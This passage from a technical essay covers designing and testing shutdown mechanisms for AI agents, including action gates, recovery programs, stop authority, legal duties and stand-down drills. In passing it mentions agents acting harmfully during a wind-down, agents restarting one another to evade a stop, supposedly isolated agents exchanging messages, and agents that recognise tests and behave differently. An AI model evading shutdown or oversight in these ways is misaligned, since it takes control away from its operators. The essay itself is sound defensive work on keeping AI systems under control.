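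The repair works only if every action with an outside effect passes through the gate, a condition that security engineers call complete mediation. If a developer forgets to connect one tool, that tool acts without permission and nobody notices. Khan therefore also tested operating system rules that block every network connection except the one to the gate. A forgotten tool then produces an error the first time someone uses it, which makes the mistake much easier to find. Shared files and communication within the same machine need further restrictions.

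A tool may also receive permission just before the stop order and act just after it, so the operator has to treat that action as in doubt. The gate blocks everything from a cancelled run, including refunds and lock releases, so whoever cleans up has to submit those actions as part of a new run. If an agent keeps something safe, for example by adjusting a cooling system, blocking every command is hazardous unless a backup controller has already taken over.

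### Immediate halt or wind-down

An immediate halt leaves the agent's work as it was, including half-finished payments and servers that receive no traffic. A wind-down takes the work to a safe state first. But an agent that carries out its own wind-down gets more time to act, and its conduct may be the reason for the stop. An agent that makes a call every two seconds can make 30 more in a one-minute wind-down, and the deletion at PocketOS took only one call.

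A rough calculation shows when that extra time is worth the risk. Let *L* be the loss from leaving the work half-finished, *H* the harm that a misbehaving agent could do during the wind-down, and *p* the probability that it is misbehaving. Assume that a sound agent winds down without loss, while a misbehaving one causes the harm and also leaves the work unfinished:

expected loss from an immediate halt = L

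expected loss from a wind-down by the agent = p (H + L)

The immediate halt is better when *p* is greater than L / (H + L). The figures in the table are assumed.

| Work | Loss if half-finished | Possible harm during wind-down | Halt immediately if the probability of misbehaviour exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying invoices | €2,000 | €100,000 | 2% |
| Controlling a chemical process | €1,000,000 | €100,000 | 91% |

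For invoices, even a slight suspicion justifies an immediate halt, but for the chemical process, halting with nothing to take over would usually be worse than letting a suspect agent continue. The operator has to decide before knowing *p*, since odd behaviour may come from an attack, a fault in the model or a badly worded instruction.

Much of this conflict disappears if the agent stops immediately and a separate recovery program winds down its work. The recovery program has its own credentials, so revoking the agent's does not disable it. A stop could then go as follows:

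1. The gate refuses any further action from the agent's run.
2. The harness stops calling the model, and the operator revokes the agent's credentials.
3. The recovery program reads the harness's log and asks the services about every action in doubt.
4. Under its own credentials, it cancels or completes the actions for which it has instructions.
5. It checks that scheduled jobs and other agents have stopped, and passes the rest to a person.

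At the web shop, the recovery program would cancel the remaining emails, suspend the price job and send a stop order to the second agent's harness. A person would decide what to do about stock the second agent had already ordered.

This arrangement takes a lot of work, because somebody has to write and test recovery steps for every tool and update them whenever a tool changes. If the company adds a tool on Monday and its recovery steps on Friday, any halt in between may leave work that the program cannot deal with.

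The recovery program also creates a security risk. Credentials that can cancel orders and issue refunds are valuable to a thief, and a bug could make the program use them when nothing is wrong. The company can keep them locked until someone orders a stop, but then whatever unlocks them has to work during the emergency. The program also needs a log, a network and a power supply that keep working through whatever caused the stop.

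A simple recovery program cannot judge whether the agent's task was legitimate. If the agent was paying a fraudulent invoice in instalments, the program must not make the next payment. It should therefore take only steps that are right whatever the reason for the stop. Everything else has to wait for a person, and the work must be able to stay safe until then.

The agent also becomes less useful, because the harness has to refuse some actions that would probably have gone well in order to keep the agent's work recoverable. None of this is worth building for an agent that drafts reports, since an immediate halt leaves at worst an unfinished draft. It is easier to justify for an agent that moves money or changes live servers.

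Some stops can also be partial. Bengio and colleagues recommend escalating measures, from slowing the agent to pausing it, isolating it and finally ending it completely. Slowing the agent helps when harm builds up gradually. For example, cutting the web shop's emails from 50 a second to one gives staff fifty times as long to react before a given number go out. But slowing does little against a single command that deletes a database.

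### Who may order the stop

Perez argues that a stop button needs wiring and also rules about who may use it, what evidence justifies using it, and whose judgement counts when people disagree.

Giving everyone permission to order a stop does not guarantee that anyone will. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them, and he died ten days later. A company that lets any employee halt an agent should still name one person on each shift whose job is to halt it. The company can let many people order a pause that is known to be safe in every phase of the work, and restrict who may restart the agent.

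Perez's analysis of 1,213 reported AI incidents, selected from about 1,400, suggests that whether the legal authority or the technology for a stop is missing depends on the kind of system. Nobody stopped the system in about 80% of the cases. In 632 of them a stop was possible in principle, but the authority did not exist (506 cases) or the technology did not (126 cases). For agentic systems the pattern was reversed, with the technology missing in 30 of 35 cases, most of which involved vehicles or robots.

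Two language models coded the incidents, and Perez settled many of their disagreements. He also classified most deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps, which considerably raises the number of legal gaps. The 35 agentic cases are too few for a precise estimate, but they fit the engineering evidence. Giving an official the power to stop an agent achieves little if nobody can reach its jobs and credentials.

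An order aimed at a model also affects far more people than an order aimed at one agent. On 12 June 2026 the US government told Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone and did not fully restore access until 1 July. If 50,000 agents had been running on one of those models and 2% had been partway through a payment, 1,000 payments would have needed checking at once.

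A company whose agents move money therefore needs a recovery program that does not use the same model. An Axios report that Perez cites gives Anthropic's deadline as 90 minutes. That would be long enough for most agents to finish or cancel a payment if the model's supplier immediately passes the warning on to its customers.

### What the law requires

Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding duties or powers to stop something in only seven.

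| Law | Who can or must act | What stops |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The human overseer must be able to interrupt a high-risk system; the organisation using it must suspend use if it has reason to think there is a risk | The system in operation |
| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | The head of any central government agency may require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people | The system in operation |
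| Korea, Framework Act on AI | A minister may order a company to end a violation, after an investigation | The service, if ending the violation requires it |
| Vietnam, Law on AI | Developers and providers must respond to a serious incident, and authorities may require suspension | The system in operation |
| China, generative AI measures of 2023 | Providers must stop illegal content, and regulators may suspend a service | Content or the service |
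| China, human-like AI measures of 2026 | Providers must limit or stop a service that poses a major security threat, and regulators may order a stop | The service |
| California AI Transparency Act | Providers must revoke the licence of a customer who has disabled the labelling of AI content | That customer's use |

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act comes closest to addressing safe states. It requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure, so that it can "come to a halt in a safe state". The Act does not define a safe state, so it is unclear whether "safe" describes the software or the process it controls. A specifier should assume it means the process, since high-risk systems include safety components in the electricity supply.

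The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July, has postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for systems in uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

Perez sees further gaps in the European rules. The organisation that uses a system decides for itself whether the risk is high enough to suspend it. The Act specifies whom each party must inform, but not the order in which they must act, and nobody has to confirm that the system has stopped. No public authority may use the stop button itself. A firm that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes over the provider's duties, even if another firm still runs the underlying model and is better able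 to halt it.

The United States has no AI law that lets an authority halt a running system. California and New York have passed laws that require developers to report certain incidents, including some in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, but neither law lets an authority interrupt the model.

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have gone further. It would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of the training run, the model and every derivative under their control, and to state in advance when they would do so. Developers would also have had to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, for example if a hospital or power company depended on the model.

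Representative Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the US House on 23 July 2026. It would require large developers to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off users, block a particular pattern of use and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order these measures after certain incidents, and developers would have to preserve the model and its operating records. As of 4 October, when Perez last updated his survey, the bill had one cosponsor, had gone to a House subcommittee and had not become law.

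Neither American bill specifies the order in which to apply its measures. Cutting off users before their agents have finished or cancelled a payment could leave far more payments in doubt than warning users first. The bills also do not cover the servers where customers run their agents, so a shutdown could leave a harness running with tool calls already under way.

Bengio and colleagues assign the duty to reverse an agent's effects to whoever controls the environment it runs in, which may be the company using the agent, the cloud platform or both. That is a sensible starting point, but when both share the duty, each needs to know its own tasks before an emergency. A contract between them can specify which party freezes the agent's actions, which revokes its credentials and which confirms that its jobs have stopped, with a time limit and a telephone number for each task.

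## Writing the requirement and testing it

A contract can settle who freezes an agent's actions, but nobody can test the stop until someone has written down what state the work should reach, how soon, and how long it must stay there. In the process industry, IEC 61511 already lists the items that a safety specification must contain. Lundteigen reproduces the list, which includes the safe state of the process, the expected frequency of demands, the response time, the integrity level, the plant's modes of operation and the procedure for restarting.

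Most of these also apply to a function whose safe state is not a shutdown. The list also covers how long certain equipment must survive a major accident, such as how long a valve must survive a fire. But it has no general entry for coping time or for the person or machine that takes over, so the specifier has to add both.

The safe-state entry also needs care. In Lundteigen's worked example, a gas detection function reaches its safe state once the controller has sent its alarm and action signals, even though gas may still be filling the room. This definition works because a separate specification covers the equipment that responds to the signals. For the reactor vessel, an entry such as "start command sent to the pump" would be true even if the pump had seized.

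### Eleven fields for three systems

The table uses assumed figures to fill in the specification for the reactor vessel, the fixed-wing drone and the payment agent. The response time runs from the trigger until the first stage is in place.

| Field | Emergency-cooled vessel | Fixed-wing drone | Payment agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Runaway reaction | Collision with the ground | Duplicate or missing payment |
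| Operating phase | Reaction at 400 K | Flight near high ground | Payment requested, result not yet recorded |
| Trigger | Mains power fails | The next command would leave the recoverable set | Stop order, crash or lost connection |
| First stage and coping time | Cool on batteries, 90 minutes | Holding circle, 80 minutes | Block new actions, 4 hours until the invoice falls due |
| Next stage | Dump the batch into cold water at minute 60, or at once if cooling fails | Leave for the landing site by minute 50 | Query the bank, and trust "no record" only after 12 minutes |
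| Final state | Cold, diluted batch | On the ground, engine off | Payment recorded, or money released |
| Dependencies | Pumps, batteries, coolant, stirrer, temperature sensor, dump valves | Engine, fuel, flight sensors, terrain map, backup controller | Log, request key, bank's query service, recovery program |
| Response time | Coolant flowing within 1 minute | Turn begins within 0.5 seconds | New actions blocked within 1 second |
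| Integrity target | At most 5 runaways in 10,000 power cuts | Less than 1 dangerous failure in a million flight hours | At most 5 wrong payments in 1,000 halts (provisional) |
| Who takes over | Shift supervisor, with an automatic dump if nobody acts | Backup controller, then a remote pilot | Recovery program, then a named accountant |
| Condition for restart | Mains stable, batteries charged, contents of the vessel known | Steady flight well inside the recoverable set, and the pilot's approval | No request in doubt, saved state corrected, and the accountant's approval |

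The vessel's integrity target comes from a division. Suppose the mains fail once in five years, and the company accepts one runaway from this cause in 10,000 years:

target = accepted frequency / frequency of demands = 0.0001 / 0.2 = 0.0005

This target falls in the SIL 3 range. If every power cut outlasted the batteries, the batch would always have to go into the dump tank. In that case, a single dump valve that sticks on one demand in 500 would have a failure probability of 0.002, four times the target. Two valves side by side, with 5% of failures affecting both, would reduce this to about 0.0001. Better pumps would save some batches but would hardly reduce the number of runaways, because the dump valves open early if the cooling fails. The specifier can see this only by setting the target for the whole sequence, not just the pumps.

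### The entries that are hard to fill for an agent

A chemical process goes through the same phases in every batch, but an agent chooses its own steps. The harness therefore has to infer the current phase from its log, and the specification has to cover sequences that nobody planned. The coping time depends on other people, because a colleague may see an unpaid invoice and pay it by hand an hour after the halt. The twelve-minute wait depends on a limit that the bank may not publish.

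The integrity target is the hardest entry because showing that the system meets it takes failure data, and little exists. Simulations such as Li's do not show how often real banks produce the faults. Setting the target is easy. For example, if the company halts agents during a payment 200 times a year and accepts one wrong payment a year, the target is 0.005 wrong payments per halt.

For physical devices, engineers can collect data from equipment in use. Lundteigen cites a suggestion by the certification company Exida that a manufacturer should have 30 million operating hours from at least ten different applications. A thousand devices running continuously would take 3.4 years to reach that figure. A software upgrade can invalidate the data, so a company that changed its agent's model or harness every few months would have to keep restarting the count. Hours are also a poor measure for an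 agent, which may fail because of an unusual invoice rather than long use.

Lundteigen adds that the current edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, does not permit AI in safety functions. Her reasons include that training data specify an AI system's behaviour only implicitly and that engineers cannot review the result as they would ordinary code. The practical answer is to assign the integrity target to the conventional parts (the gate that blocks actions, the log and the recovery program) and to assume that the model does nothing to help. Those parts are still software, so the evidence for them has to come mainly from review and testing.

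### Running on backup power for the full time

A one-minute test shows that the vessel's emergency pump starts. The specification requires cooling for 75 minutes, because the dump begins at minute 60 and takes 15 minutes. Only a test of at least 75 minutes can show whether the installation can provide cooling for that long.

For such a run, the crew fills the vessel with a harmless liquid and uses a separately powered heater to supply as much heat as the reaction would. They then open the installation's main breaker instead of just switching the pump to its battery, which also cuts power to equipment that nobody listed as a dependency, such as the battery room's cooling fan. The crew records the coolant flow, battery voltage and motor temperature until the end, and opens the dump valves last, when the batteries are weakest. At Fukushima, the crew of Unit 3 needed a relief valve to open at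 about the time the batteries ran out.

Suppose the outlet of the coolant tank sits too high, so the pump cannot reach the last fifth of the water. The supply then lasts 72 minutes instead of 90, but the vessel needs 75. A one-hour test would miss the fault. The crew also has to repeat the full run at intervals, because batteries lose capacity with age, and after any change that adds to the load.

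The test leaves the batteries flat. If the mains failed before they recharged, a vessel full of reacting material would have no cooling. The plant should therefore run the test when the vessel holds nothing reactive, and resume production only after the batteries have recharged.

### The Chernobyl test of April 1986

Unit 4 of the Chernobyl nuclear power station, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded during a test of backup power. Its coolant pumps needed electricity even after a power failure. According to the industry magazine Nuclear Engineering International, the staff wanted to shorten the time the pumps were without power by using the remaining energy of a turbine as it slowed down. In the terms used for the vessel, the spinning turbine was a first stage with a very short coping time. Earlier tests had given unsatisfactory results, according to an operator's account in the same magazine.

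The plan called for the reactor to produce 700 MW of heat. *The Chernobyl Accident* (INSAG-7), a 1992 report by the IAEA's nuclear safety advisory group, describes how the test departed from the plan. The reactor first ran at half power for about 11 hours, which was not an intended part of the test. Its power later fell to 30 MW, and the staff could not bring it back to 700 MW. They decided on the spot to run the test at 200 MW.

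By then they had withdrawn almost all the control rods. The World Nuclear Association's *Sequence of Events* puts the remaining margin at the equivalent of eight rods, below the minimum of 15 required by the operating procedures. In this state the reactor was unstable because more steam in the cooling water sped up the chain reaction, which produced more heat and so more steam.

At 1:23:04 a.m., the staff shut off the steam to the turbine, and the four pumps it powered began to slow. The other four pumps ran on an outside supply. At 1:23:40, someone pressed the emergency shutdown button. Three seconds later, the protection system signalled that the power was rising too fast.

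The shutdown itself probably contributed to the surge. A length of graphite hung below the neutron-absorbing part of each rod. When a rod was fully withdrawn, its graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. As the rod started to move down, the graphite displaced this water. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite, so the chain reaction in the lower part of the core sped up at first. The rods needed 18 seconds to go in completely, far longer than the surge took to begin.

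The IAEA's advisory group is not certain what started the surge, but thinks the slower flow of water probably produced more steam and that the rods were then probably a decisive factor. An article in Nuclear Engineering International disputes the first part, arguing that the flow fell by only 10% in the 36 seconds before operators pressed the emergency stop button, that the automatic regulator compensated, and that the power did not rise. If so, most of the harm came from the emergency stop and little from the slowing turbine. The advisory group considers the exact trigger less important than the existence of such a flaw. Engineers had found it at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania in 1983, and nobody had corrected it.

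Testing a stop can therefore itself be hazardous. The test at Chernobyl brought the reactor into a state that no independent body had examined and in which the emergency stop was dangerous. A test plan needs an entry condition, limits, a person with the authority to abort, and a way to abort safely under the test conditions. The entry condition at Chernobyl was 700 MW, and the test should have ended when the reactor did not meet it. The IAEA group similarly says that when a procedure does not work, staff should stop testing while they evaluate any change through a preplanned process.

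The plan must also state which protections the test disables, and for how long. At Chernobyl the emergency core cooling stayed disconnected throughout the 11 hours at half power, although the group believes this did not affect the accident. The operator concedes that the safety section of the test programme looked blank, but says the staff had already carried out the measures and the programme listed them as preparatory work. That may be true, but the people on shift could not learn from a list of preparatory work when to abandon the test.

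### Stopping an agent at every phase of a run

An agent test can also do real damage if the agent has live credentials, so the first runs should use a simulated bank. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, describes a suitable test, based largely on experience of building a desktop harness. A script takes the place of the model, so every run requests the same tools in the same order. The tester then orders a stop at each of these points:

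- before the harness sends a request to the model
- while the model's reply is arriving
- while a person is deciding whether to approve an action
- during a slow hook, a small program that the harness runs at set moments
- while a tool is running
- while the harness is waiting to retry after a failure

The tester runs the approval and hook cases thirty times each, because the result may depend on which of two events happens a few milliseconds earlier. The tester orders the events by sequence number, since two events can have the same timestamp.

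After each stop, the tester checks that the harness has started no new tool and sent no new request, that every process from the run has ended, and that the records are accurate. Someone should also click "allow" on an approval request that was open when the stop arrived, and the harness has to refuse the approval.

Joshi's own harness failed part of this test. When Joshi interrupted a 30-second command, the harness immediately recorded it as aborted, but the command ran to completion in all three runs. If the command had been a payment, a recovery program relying on the log would have treated a completed payment as unfinished. When Joshi instead killed the harness's main process, the command died with it, again in all three runs. A tester therefore has to try an ordered stop, a crash and a timeout separately, just as an analyst of a chemical process lists each way of stopping on its own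 line.

The wording of the log affects what the agent does next. If a call ran but the log records that it did not, the agent may pay twice. If the stop closed a request but the log records that a person refused it, the agent may never make a payment that is due. Joshi's harness marks any call cut off by a crash as "outcome unknown", even one that never started. The label is inaccurate for such a call, but it is the safer error because it leads to an unnecessary query rather than a second payment.

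Joshi's harness passes each log entry to the operating system before the tool starts, so the entry survives if the harness is killed. But the entry may not yet be on the disk, in which case a power cut would erase it. Killing the harness doesn't test for this loss. For an agent that makes payments, the tester should also cut the power to the test machine and check whether the request key is still in the log.

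Late effects take the most time to test. With six halt points, three ways of stopping and thirty repeats of each combination, the payment agent needs 540 runs. If the tester watches the simulated bank for 15 minutes after each run, the testing takes 135 hours on one machine, or just under seven hours on twenty.

Thirty passes are weaker evidence than they sound. A timing fault that appears in one stop out of a hundred would escape thirty repeats about 74% of the time. If *n* independent runs all pass, the tester can be 95% confident that the probability of failure is below roughly:

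3 / n

Thirty runs therefore only rule out failure rates above about 10%. Supporting the payment agent's target of 0.005 takes about 600 runs, which must resemble the halts that happen in practice. The tester cannot reach 600 by adding up runs from different halt points, because a fault may affect only one of them. Intermittent failures also deserve attention. One of Joshi's stop tests failed once in ten grouped runs without a known cause, and rerunning it until it passed would have discarded the most useful result.

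A test can also pass even when the system is faulty. Joshi suggests checking for this by planting faults. For example, the tester can remove the line of code that checks for a stop order. The test should then report a failure.

### Stand-down drills for groups of agents

The opinion article *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down*, in Homeland Security News Wire, calls for a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation orders its agents to stop, then checks that they can no longer reach any system and have stopped all activity. The article argues that agents should get no access to systems until they have passed the drill, and that the drill must involve agents working as a team. It cites OpenAI's security test in July, in which supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

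A group of agents can fail to stop even if each agent stops correctly by itself. Suppose each of two purchasing agents restarts the other if it goes silent for a second. If the stop command reaches one agent two seconds before the other, the second agent restarts the first. Twelve agents can be stopped in 479 million different sequences, too many to test. Blocking all their actions at a shared gate before stopping any of them makes the sequence much less important.

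A drill for these twelve agents could use a copy of the purchasing system with simulated suppliers. Staff give the order when the agents are busiest, then make four checks:

1. They try every agent's credentials from another machine, and each service should refuse them.
2. They look for running processes, scheduled jobs and unread messages between agents.
3. They watch the simulated suppliers for orders that arrive late.
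4. They start a new agent with access to the group's shared memory and see whether it takes up the old work.

The fourth check is based on Lu's warning that saved instructions, shared memory and changed settings can affect other agents after a run has ended. Lu also recommends that an independent verifier do the checking, using criteria that neither the agents nor the shutdown software can change. In an emergency, the verifier should not delay the stop, but should check afterwards what is still running.

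At least one member of the group should be a script that ignores the order and keeps calling tools. Otherwise the drill may measure only how cooperative the agents are, and Lu notes that a capable agent may recognise a test and behave differently. A pass is much better evidence when the gate blocked the uncooperative script than when all twelve agents chose to stop. Even then, it covers only the conditions the staff checked and the configuration they used, so they need to run another drill whenever there is a new model, tool or permission.

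The drill should continue until the group is ready to restart. Lu asks that the configuration be checked and any saved state reviewed before testing resumes, and the payment agent must also have no request in doubt. If the staff need five hours to reach that point and the invoices are due in four, the company has failed the drill, even if every agent stopped within a second.
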